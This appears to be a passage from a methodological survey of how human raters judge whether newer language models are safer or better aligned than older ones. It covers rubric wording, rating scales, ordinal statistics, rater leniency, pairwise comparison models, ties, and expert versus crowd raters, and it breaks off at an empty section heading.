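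The rubric's author then makes the choices that raters would otherwise have made. Röttger and colleagues point out that detailed guidelines must settle on one belief among several, and that the process can disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part in it. A developer that writes both the principles for training a model and the rubric for judging it also has a conflict of interest, because a high score may mean only that the model does what the developer trained it to do. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger group of people should redevelop them.

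The main reply is that a vague criterion passes the choice of standard to the raters, and so to whoever recruits them, without anyone having to defend it. Critics can at least dispute an explicit rubric. Because Bai and colleagues published their instruction about evasiveness, readers can see how it favoured the new models and argue about whether it should have. Critics can't argue about OpenAI's "undesired" responses in the same way.

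This reply works only if the rubric is public. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower revealed in 2021. The moderators had a detailed standard, but users could not challenge it while it was secret.

If developers also release the outputs, critics can rescore them under a different definition. Yang and colleagues published theirs, so anyone who thinks their rubrics miss something important can write another and have lawyers score the same answers. A developer could test a second definition before making a claim, by randomly assigning raters to two defensible definitions of "harmless", as Röttger and colleagues did with hate speech. If the new model won under both, critics would have much less reason to think the wording had decided the result. If it won under only one, the developer would have to say which definition it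 meant by "better aligned", and why.

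## How the rating scale shapes the scores

The response format limits how finely raters can express their judgments. For absolute ratings, most researchers use a Likert scale, a short row of ordered options such as 1 to 5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text (56%) used one.

### Points, labels and sliders

The simplest format, yes or no, is quick to use, and having few response options was associated with better reproducibility in the repeats described earlier. But it doesn't record severity. Suppose a new model's worst replies to suicidal users are cold, where the old model's were dangerous. If clinicians label both kinds "undesirable", the count doesn't change. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, consider yes-or-no questions reasonable when the difference between systems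 is large. If the difference turns out to be small, the researchers have collected data they can't use. Starting with five or more points is safer, because they can combine points later.

Extra points on a scale help only if raters understand them the same way, so many researchers describe them in words. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of four older models and their successors, from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). Each point has a description. Mild harm, for instance, has a "minor, negligible impact", and extreme harm may be irreversible.

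A scale's midpoint needs particular care. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four raters scored the safety of responses on a scale where 3 meant "Neutral". Its description covered both minor safety concerns and generally acceptable content, so a rater with a slight worry and a rater with none could both choose it. The paper also gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another, and 3 is above the middle of a 0 to 5 scale.

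Raters using a slider move a pointer along a line labelled only at its ends. *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared a slider with seven labelled points in six experiments on weather forecasts and image descriptions. Different people used the two formats, yet the systems' average scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. Out of a possible 166 significant differences between systems, the slider detected 73 and the seven-point scale 69. Raters strongly preferred the slider, but the choice of format hardly affected the results. Individual ratings were much less stable than the averages. When the same people rated the same texts again in the same format, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59 to 0.70.

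### The same items on three ranges

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks (standard test sets), on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart. They could give fractional scores on all three, so the study tests how people use different ranges, not how many options they need.

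| Range | ICC among people (average of 12) | ICC among models (average of 6) | ICC between the people's average and the models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 range, which matters to anyone who wants an automated grader to match human scores. This result is much weaker evidence that people themselves judge more reliably on that range. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single student's rating was about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three ranges. The dip at 0–10 comes almost entirely from the six men, whose ICC fell to 0.836 from about 0.90 on the other ranges, while the women's stayed at 0.932. In a group of six, one or two people who used the range unusually could cause that drop.

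Results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the pooled figures don't show. The three benchmarks most closely related to alignment are ToxiGen (how toxic a remark is), TruthfulQA (whether an answer is true) and MT-Bench (the quality of a chatbot's answers, including helpfulness).

| Benchmark | Among people: 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | People and models: 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
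| ToxiGen | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

People and models agreed most on a 0 to 5 scale for four of the six benchmarks, on a 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench, and on a 0 to 100 scale for a test of sentence similarity. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

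Li and colleagues call the high pooled values a "reliability illusion". On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement among the models was 0.944 overall but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. This is partly because the pool's wide mix of toxic remarks, sentence pairs and chatbot answers raises the ICC even if raters have trouble telling a good chatbot answer from a slightly better one. A developer who reports one ICC for harmful and harmless prompts together may create the same illusion.

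Changing the scale can affect models' verdicts as well as their agreement. According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), about one text in five moves to a different category when a language model scores it on a differently designed scale. For people, the students' results suggest that the range has a small effect on reliability, but the students did not compare an old model with a new one, so a different range could still change which model scores higher.

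### What an average assumes

Researchers usually average ratings, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But the ratings only indicate an order. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5.

The numbers assigned to the ratings can determine which model scores better. Suppose that, on the harm scale used by Ford and colleagues, every answer from an old model gets a 2, while a new model gets a 1 for 80% of its answers and a 5 ("extremely harmful") for the other 20%. The old model averages 2.0 and the new one 1.8, so the new one seems safer, though few people would call it better aligned when a fifth of its answers could do irreversible damage. If "extremely harmful" counts as 10 instead of 5, the new model averages 2.8 and the old one seems safer.

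There is a simple way to tell when the numbering matters. If $v_k$ is the value given to point $k$ on a five-point scale, then

$$\text{average} = v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5}(v_k - v_{k-1})\,P(Y \ge k),$$

where $P(Y \ge k)$ is the share of ratings at point $k$ or above. A model with a smaller share at or above every point therefore has the lower average under any increasing set of values. In the example the shares cross. The new model has fewer answers rated 2 or above (20% against 100%) but more rated 3 or above (20% against none), so the verdict depends on how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. Readers can make this check only if researchers publish the full distribution of ratings.

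A *cumulative link model* is a form of analysis that avoids assuming equal steps. It supposes that a rater has a continuous impression of each answer and gives a higher score whenever the impression passes the next of several cutpoints, which can be any distance apart. In one common version,

$$P(Y \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \beta - u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\tau_k$ is the cutpoint above score $k$, $\beta$ is the AI model's advantage over a baseline and $u$ is the rater's leniency.

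Syiem and Velloso give an example in which 10% of ratings are 1 and 15% are 2. The first two cutpoints are then −1.28 and −0.67, because 10% of a standard normal curve lies below the first and 25% below the second. If a new model raised impressions by half a standard deviation, the share of 1s would fall to about 4% and the share of 2s to about 8%. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the new model's advantage together.

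Statisticians have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to average ratings. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) defends averaging by quoting the view that researchers may use standard methods on Likert data "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Syiem and Velloso report that the current dispute is about totals over several related questions. For a single question, which is what raters of model outputs usually answer, they find broad agreement that it is inappropriate to treat the steps between ratings as equal. Yet in their sample of 94 papers on human-computer interaction from 2024, 319 of 527 statistical tests relied on numerical distances between ratings. Of these, 154 were tests that many researchers choose because they believe the tests don't assume equal steps.

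A standard analysis of the ratings may miss a real improvement. In simulations by Howcroft and Rieser, an ordinal analysis of 50 items detected real differences about as often as a standard analysis of 100. However, they generated the ratings with an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis, and they simulated only real differences, so the comparison does not cover false alarms. A basic ordinal model would also not settle the example of the 80% and the 20%, because it assumes that the new model shifts all impressions by the same amount.

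Averages can mislead even when the steps on the scale are equal, because raters have to round. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that rounding can reverse a preference when the true gap is less than one point. For example, if a rater always rounds up and model X's answers are all worth 3.0, they score 3. Half of model Y's answers are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, an average of 2.6, but they score 3 and 4, so Y appears to win by half a point.

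Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also asked 90 people to judge stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Five-point ratings gave the expected result in only two of five comparisons, while asking about the chance that one system was the better writer gave it in all five. The five-point averages did put the four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, which makes the failure less serious, though two of the three gaps were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say their tests had almost full power to detect gaps of the observed size, but that is hard to reconcile with the tests' failure to detect them.

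### Lenient and strict raters

A strict rater lowers both models' average scores equally only if they judge both models equally often. Suppose two equally good models each supply 100 answers, which are split between a lenient rater whose scores average 4 and a strict rater whose scores average 3. If the lenient rater happens to receive 70 of model A's answers but only 30 of model B's, model A will average about 3.7 and model B about 3.3.

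| | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 answers, average 4 | 30 answers, average 3 | 3.7 |
| Model B | 30 answers, average 4 | 70 answers, average 3 | 3.3 |

Model A leads by 0.4 although neither rater saw any difference. If each rater judged 50 answers from each model, both models would average 3.5. Researchers who already have the uneven ratings can compare each rater's average scores for the two models, which gives 4 − 4 = 0 for one rater and 3 − 3 = 0 for the other. In larger studies, an analysis with a term for each rater's leniency, like $u$ in the formula above, makes the same correction.

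Subtracting each rater's own average corrects imperfectly for leniency when the models are split unevenly between raters. If model A were really one point better, this method would give it a lead of only 0.84, because the lenient rater sees more of model A and part of what looks like leniency is A's real advantage. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that also dividing by each rater's spread, known as z-scoring, does not solve the problem of unequal steps on the scale.

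Steen and Markert (2021) used a balanced design in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They divided 100 documents into 20 blocks and gave each block to three raters, who judged all five summaries of each document. Their analysis also allowed for raters who favour a particular system, a preference that a single leniency term cannot capture.

If no one rates both the older and the newer models, no analysis can separate differences between raters from differences between models. Ford and colleagues included a term for each rater, but 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated their successors. The rater terms can correct a comparison between generations only if enough people rated both. Otherwise, the scores would look the same whether the second group was stricter or the newer models were more harmful, so stricter rating could account for some of the increase in harmful answers that the study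 found in newer GPT and Claude models.

Researchers can also try to prevent differences in leniency by giving all raters the same reference point. In *magnitude estimation*, raters score each output relative to a reference with a fixed value. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested this with 40 crowd workers per format in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*. When workers rated the readability of chatbot replies on a six-point scale, the ICC was 0.59 if differences in leniency counted as disagreement and 0.75 if they were ignored. The gap suggests that raters who ranked the replies similarly were using different parts of the scale. When workers scored replies against a human-written one worth 100, both ICCs were 0.95.

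That is a large gain, but some of it may come from how Santhanam and Shaikh rescaled the scores before calculating the ICC. Readability and coherence scores also correlated with each other at 0.79 under magnitude estimation, but at only 0.1 on the six-point scale. Raters using magnitude estimation may have agreed more because they were giving one overall impression twice, in which case the method made the scores more reliable but less valid.

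### When most answers get the top score

A *ceiling effect* occurs when so many answers earn the top score that the scale can't show which of them are better. Steen and Markert found one when summaries were rated on a seven-point scale. Most summaries repeated nothing, so most judgments of repetition were a 7, and the ratings barely separated the systems. Ratings of coherence were more spread out and separated most of the systems. The surgeons who gave most chatbot answers the highest mark for accuracy also had no higher mark to give a better answer.

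The cumulative link model can show how much a ceiling hides. Here a new model improves raters' impressions by the same half a standard deviation each time, from different starting points:

| Old model's answers with the top score | New model's answers with the top score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 95% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

In the last row, with 500 answers per model, about five of the old model's answers and one of the new model's would fall short of the top score. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a study could miss an improvement that would be obvious in the first row.

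Harder prompts can keep scores from clustering at the top of the scale, but choosing prompts because the old model failed on them biases the comparison toward the new model. Researchers can also make the top label harder to earn. Belz and Kow note that the ends of a slider often describe something more extreme than raters are likely to choose. A longer scale helps only if raters use the extra points, since scores can cluster at 100 out of 100 just as they can at 5 out of 5. Pairwise comparison lets raters prefer one of two answers that would both get full marks.

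A scale also can't distinguish between texts that all get its lowest score. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a rater who gives one text the lowest score, then reads a worse one and can't score it lower. On a harm scale, the lowest score is the best one, and Ford and colleagues warn that it mixes refusals with harmless answers. A new model that replaces some refusals with useful answers therefore scores no better, and scores worse if a few of those answers are mildly harmful. Ford and colleagues' raters flagged complete refusals separately, and the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the older ones.

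## Comparing two answers or rating each alone

Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems because it needs no scale. A strict rater who finds two answers poor and a lenient one who finds both good can still agree on which is better. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its quality $q$, plus the rater's leniency $u$ and some random error $e$. The difference between the impressions of answers A and B is then

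$$(q_A + u + e_A) - (q_B + u + e_B) = q_A - q_B + (e_A - e_B),$$

and leniency has dropped out. Ratings can achieve the same if each rater judges both models equally often, but researchers have to plan for that.

Comparison removes differences in how people use a rating scale, and these can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in both formats. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Standards also shift over time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowd workers rated 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale, and 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues,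 2022) found that chatbots' scores depended heavily on the day of the study, perhaps because different crowd workers took part, so the researchers collected ratings of all four chatbots at the same time.

Some of a rater's personal habits still affect comparisons. In the painting study, one specialist never called a tie, while another called one in 25.7% of comparisons.

### From win rates to scores

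With two models, the win rate is the result. With three or more, researchers usually turn win rates into one score per model with the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{q_i}}{e^{q_i} + e^{q_j}}$$

The odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ are therefore $e^{q_i - q_j}$, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds. For example, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt.

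1. Set plain GPT-3's score at 0. The odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, give InstructGPT a score of 1.735.
2. The odds of 0.71/0.29, or 2.45, put GPT-3 with examples 0.895 below InstructGPT, at 0.84.
3. The predicted win rate of GPT-3 with examples over plain GPT-3 is $e^{0.84}/(e^{0.84}+1)$, or about 70%.

When no set of scores matches every win rate exactly, software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The Elo ratings on chatbot leaderboards use the same formula with larger units, so InstructGPT's lead of 1.735 would be about 300 Elo points. The zero point is arbitrary on both scales because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means only that a model beats the others in the study.

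### Ties

The basic model does not allow for ties, and how researchers handle them can change the result. In the first repeat of Gu and colleagues' study of summaries, where 40% of comparisons were ties, MemSum's win rate is 33% if ties count as losses, 53% if each counts as half a win, and 55% if the researchers drop them.

Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry, which Zhao and colleagues used for their paintings, gives ties a term of their own:

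$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}{e^{q_i} + e^{q_j} + \nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}$$

Here $\nu$ measures how readily raters call a tie. Ties become rarer as the gap between the models grows, and the ratio of wins to losses still determines the gap. For MemSum, $\nu$ is about 0.11 in the original study and 1.34 in the first repeat, while the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The formula separates a change in how readily raters called ties from a change in how much they preferred MemSum.

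Much of the disagreement between judges is about ties. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of answers in each language, and kappa between them and an automated grader was 0.63 to 0.66. When neither the speakers nor the grader called a tie, they picked the same winner 88–93% of the time. They picked opposite winners in the other 7–12% of these comparisons, so the paper's conclusion that they disagreed only about ties is too strong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a person and an automated grader made the same choice in 64 of 100 comparisons and directly opposite choices in only three.

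### When preferences form a cycle

One score per model cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three models, the first in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of the actual two-thirds.

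The ranking can then depend on how often researchers compare each pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the ranking is A, C, B, even though most raters prefer B to C. If C, B and A were successive releases, their developer could truthfully report twice that raters preferred the new model to the previous one, although most would choose the first release over the third. Comparing the newest model directly with several older ones would reveal the cycle.

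Individual experts seem to contradict themselves in this way rarely. In the painting study, between 0.10% and 4.47% of each specialist's sets of three paintings broke the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Random choices without ties would break it in 25% of sets. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found rates of 7.6% and 10.8% for two automated graders that judged chatbot answers. The combined result can still contain a cycle when no individual's choices do, as in the example above.

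### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, raters usually see four items and pick the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If an answer appears in eight sets and raters pick it as best in five and worst in one, it scores 0.5. One of ReproHum's most successful repeat studies, on summaries, used this format.

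To test the method, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were, collecting equal numbers of ratings and best-worst judgments. They split each set randomly into halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was far wider for some difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

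Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the judgments that ratings needed. However, each of its judgments covered four terms, while each rating covered one. That matters little for single words, but four long chatbot answers take about four times as long to read as one, so 30% of the judgments would take 120% of the reading time.

*Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains why ordinary agreement between raters is a poor test of such data. If raters split evenly over which of two similar items is best, the items receive similar scores, as they should. The same is true of pairwise comparisons, so low agreement on closely matched answers doesn't indicate that raters were careless. Splitting the judgments into halves and comparing the scores from each is a better test, because it measures whether the final scores would come out the same.

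### Experiments that compare the formats

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

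| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
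| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Alpha here measures agreement on which of two translations is better. Only side-by-side error marking in English-to-German translation raised it much, and even there it was still low. The gain in consistency is more impressive. Translators who marked one translation at a time often caught a mistake in one system's output but missed the same mistake in another's, which is unfair to the first system.

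Some of that gain may have another cause, because the translators' consistency also rose about half as much on pairs of systems they had not seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general. But the single-translation judgments date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so another year's experience could also have helped.

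The same system came out ahead in all three formats in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, one format reversed the order, but the difference in that format was not significant. But in five of the ten pairs, the difference was statistically significant (p below 0.05) in some formats and not in others. The choice of format could therefore determine whether a developer can report a significant improvement.

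Zhao and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly by using the same experts, paintings and five criteria in both formats. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a painting rated 4 beat one rated 3. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for those derived from ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the real comparisons and 28.7% in the derived ones. The experts rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so part of the gap could be due to their knowing the paintings better by then.

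The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the experts' time, while the ratings took 7. When the researchers split each group of five experts in two and correlated the halves' rankings, the average correlation was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings from about eight experts per group instead of five would close that gap and take roughly 12 hours. This calculation applies to ranking many items, whereas a study of two models needs only one comparison per prompt. The experts typically took 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair of paintings, no longer than many of them would have taken to rate two paintings.

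Two older studies show that rating answers and comparing them can give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model and found that the two formats matched on only 40.6% of pairs. They describe the rest as contradictory, which is too strong, because in 45.0% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

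A different group of 13 people used each format. Among those comparing answers, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Disagreement between raters could therefore explain many of the mismatches, even if the format had no effect.

Bansal and colleagues then used both kinds of judgment, collected from an automated grader, to train two programs that each picked the best of 64 candidate answers. When people compared the chosen answers with an older OpenAI model's, the program trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. The researchers conclude that each program does better than the other when people judge in the format it was trained on. But the gap under ratings was only 0.7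 points, so it is safer to say that comparisons showed a difference that ratings did not.

Smith and colleagues tested five ways of judging conversations with chatbots and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked best for distinguishing a chatbot trained on conversations from one that was not. The better chatbot won 85–93% of the time with this method, compared with 60–73% when people rated each chatbot alone. Rating whole conversations was slightly better than comparing them for distinguishing a large and a small version of the same chatbot. These mixed results are consistent with the ReproNLP repeats, in which systems kept their order about equally often under the two formats. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DARC* that their main conclusions about a method for choosing less divisive answers held when they replaced absolute ratings with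 pairwise scores.

### Length, confidence and forced choices

When two answers are equally good, a rater who has to choose must decide on something other than quality. Suppose a new model gives the better answer on 30% of prompts, the old model does on 10%, and the two are equally good on the other 60%. If raters choose at random on those ties, the new model's win rate is 60%. If they pick the longer answer, and the new model's answer is always longer, its win rate is 90%.

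The clearest evidence that people behave in this way comes from another of Smith and colleagues' tests. They compared two versions of one chatbot that were identical except that one had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. That version won 73–85% of side-by-side judgments, but only 52–65% when people rated each version alone and the researchers matched up the ratings afterwards. The researchers suspect that people notice length more when they see both versions together.

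Noise in the separate ratings could also have pulled those win rates towards 50%, but it did not do so for the large and small chatbots, where separate ratings gave win rates at least as high as most of the comparisons did. Length may not be superficial, since raters often explained their choices with words such as "information" and "detailed". The effect also did not appear in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, where preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, 49.5 words.

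Tripathi and colleagues studied the problem more directly, but with automated graders. They had a language model rewrite answers that a grader had judged the worse of two, making them more confident, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of those based on absolute scores. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the graders gave them identical absolute scores in 85–93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons.

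People may not share this reluctance to call ties. Song and colleagues' translators judged two translations equal more often when comparing them side by side than when marking errors in each separately. Error scores can take many values, so they are rarely equal, whereas ratings on a short scale often are. The experiment on graders is a good reason to test whether people are as easily swayed, but it is weak evidence that they are. Offering raters a tie option and reporting how often they use it would at least show how many choices were close.

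### What a win rate leaves out

A more basic limitation is that comparisons give no absolute level. Here are two invented studies with 100 prompts each:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| New model's win rate | 80% | 46% |
| Old model's unacceptable answers | 30 | 10 |
| New model's unacceptable answers | 30 | 0 |

In the first study, both models fail on the same 30 prompts. Raters prefer the new model's answer on 24 of these and on 56 of the other 70, perhaps because it writes better, so it wins 80% of comparisons even though it fails as often as the old model. In the second study, the old model gives dangerous answers to ten prompts and the new model to none. The new model wins those ten comparisons but only 36 of the other 90, where raters find it a little dull, so it loses overall despite being much safer.

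Researchers can recover the missing level by also collecting absolute judgments, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Zhao and colleagues used a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed points for the scores from comparisons. Without fixed points, two ways of calculating scores ranked the paintings almost identically (a correlation of 0.999) but differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Adding the fixed points reduced that difference to 0.16. In a safety study, experts could write a barely acceptable answer to each prompt, and raters could judge whether the new model's answer was better or worse.

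### Which claims each format supports

| Claim about the new model | Pairwise comparisons | Absolute judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer it to the old model | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence, which can miss small preferences |
| It gives fewer unacceptable answers | No evidence unless raters also say which answers are unacceptable | Direct evidence, if the same raters judge both models |
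| It is safe enough | No evidence without a fixed standard of acceptability | Necessary, together with a limit on failures set in advance |

InstructGPT's 85% win rate supports a claim of the first kind. The absolute labels from OpenAI's clinicians are the right type of evidence for the second kind, but they can't support the third without base rates.

Publishing the base rates would solve only part of the problem. Whether a model is safe enough depends on its own failure rate, so there is no second model to cancel out the raters' leniency. If a developer allows at most 2% unacceptable answers, one group of clinicians might find 1.5% and approve the model, while a stricter group finds 3% and rejects it.

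## Who does the judging

Whoever picks the raters helps set the standard a model has to meet. Researchers usually choose crowd workers, domain experts or themselves.

| | Crowd workers | Domain experts | Authors of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can check | Whether an answer is clear, offensive or welcome | Facts and professional practice | Whether an answer fits the criterion as they meant it |
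| Cost | Low hourly pay, but often several raters per item | High hourly pay, and few people available | No extra pay, but very few people |
| Likely bias | Towards answers that are long or seem well meant | Towards the standards of a profession or an employer | Towards the result they hope for |

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 crowd workers £9 an hour, the rate that the recruitment platform Prolific recommends. Experts cost more, and whether they are worth the money depends on the kind of error crowd workers make. If the errors are random, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of crowd ratings whose average is as reliable as one expert rating:

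$$k = \frac{r_e(1-r_c)}{r_c(1-r_e)}$$

Here $r_e$ and $r_c$ are the reliabilities of a single expert rating and a single crowd rating. If $r_e$ is 0.6 and $r_c$ is 0.3, then $k$ is 3.5, and expert ratings are better value only if each one costs less than 3.5 times as much as a crowd rating.

The calculation fails if crowd workers as a group see something differently from experts, as they seem to with empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and crowd workers judge 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things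 were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, and the others thought it validated the person's feelings, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more. One group of crowd workers had an hour of training, and another group's ratings were averaged across several people, but neither matched the experts.

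The three experts also co-wrote the paper, and their team had designed one of the four questionnaires. This does not seem to have helped them agree, since their mean kappa was 0.55 on their own questionnaire and 0.60 on another team's. They may still share a view of empathy that other specialists would dispute.

The people who write the rating guidelines can also shape the reference answers that researchers use to check other raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a set of safety ratings whose expert labels come from in-house specialists who also define the raters' guidelines. An outsider who disagrees with one of these labels may have misjudged the answer or may reject the guidelines.

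### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

In 2021 Freitag and colleagues reported that professionals and crowd workers ranked machine-translation systems differently. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) made a similar comparison for chatbots and found that the two groups produced the same ranking, although they often disagreed about individual answers.

The data came from MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 pairwise comparisons among six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point preference scale. The collection's makers had assumed that raters within a pool do not differ, but the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting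 ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Both pools produced the same overall ranking of the six models.

Jha found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. On 246 items where each group was internally unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The six models also ranked in the same order under both groups' verdicts.

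Rating mistakes alone could produce the whole 9.2%, even if experts and crowd workers want the same things. Suppose that all raters have the same preferences, that one answer in each pair is better, and that every rater picks it 82% of the time. Two raters who agree will both be right in 0.82² / (0.82² + 0.18²), or about 95%, of cases. Two such pairs of raters will pick opposite winners in about 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or roughly 9%, of cases. Comparing one expert with the other expert, and then with a crowd worker, would help separate mistakes from a real difference between the pools, but Jha reports only how often the experts disagreed with each other.

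Each pool has only two raters, so anyone using the full collection needs a rule for when the two disagree. Each rule in the table ranks the three possible verdicts, and a split pool is assigned whichever of its two verdicts ranks higher.

| How a split pool is settled | Verdicts differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
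| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The first two rows show the same disagreements, about 265 items with opposite winners. They make up 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous items and 2.5% of all 10,461. The last rule lets one vote win an item for A but requires two for B, although B won 1.78 times as often as A in the collection. Jha attributes the changed ranking to that imbalance, since the mirror-image rule leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who saw the votes before choosing a rule could still pick one that produced the ranking they wanted.

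### Would a longer ranking survive?

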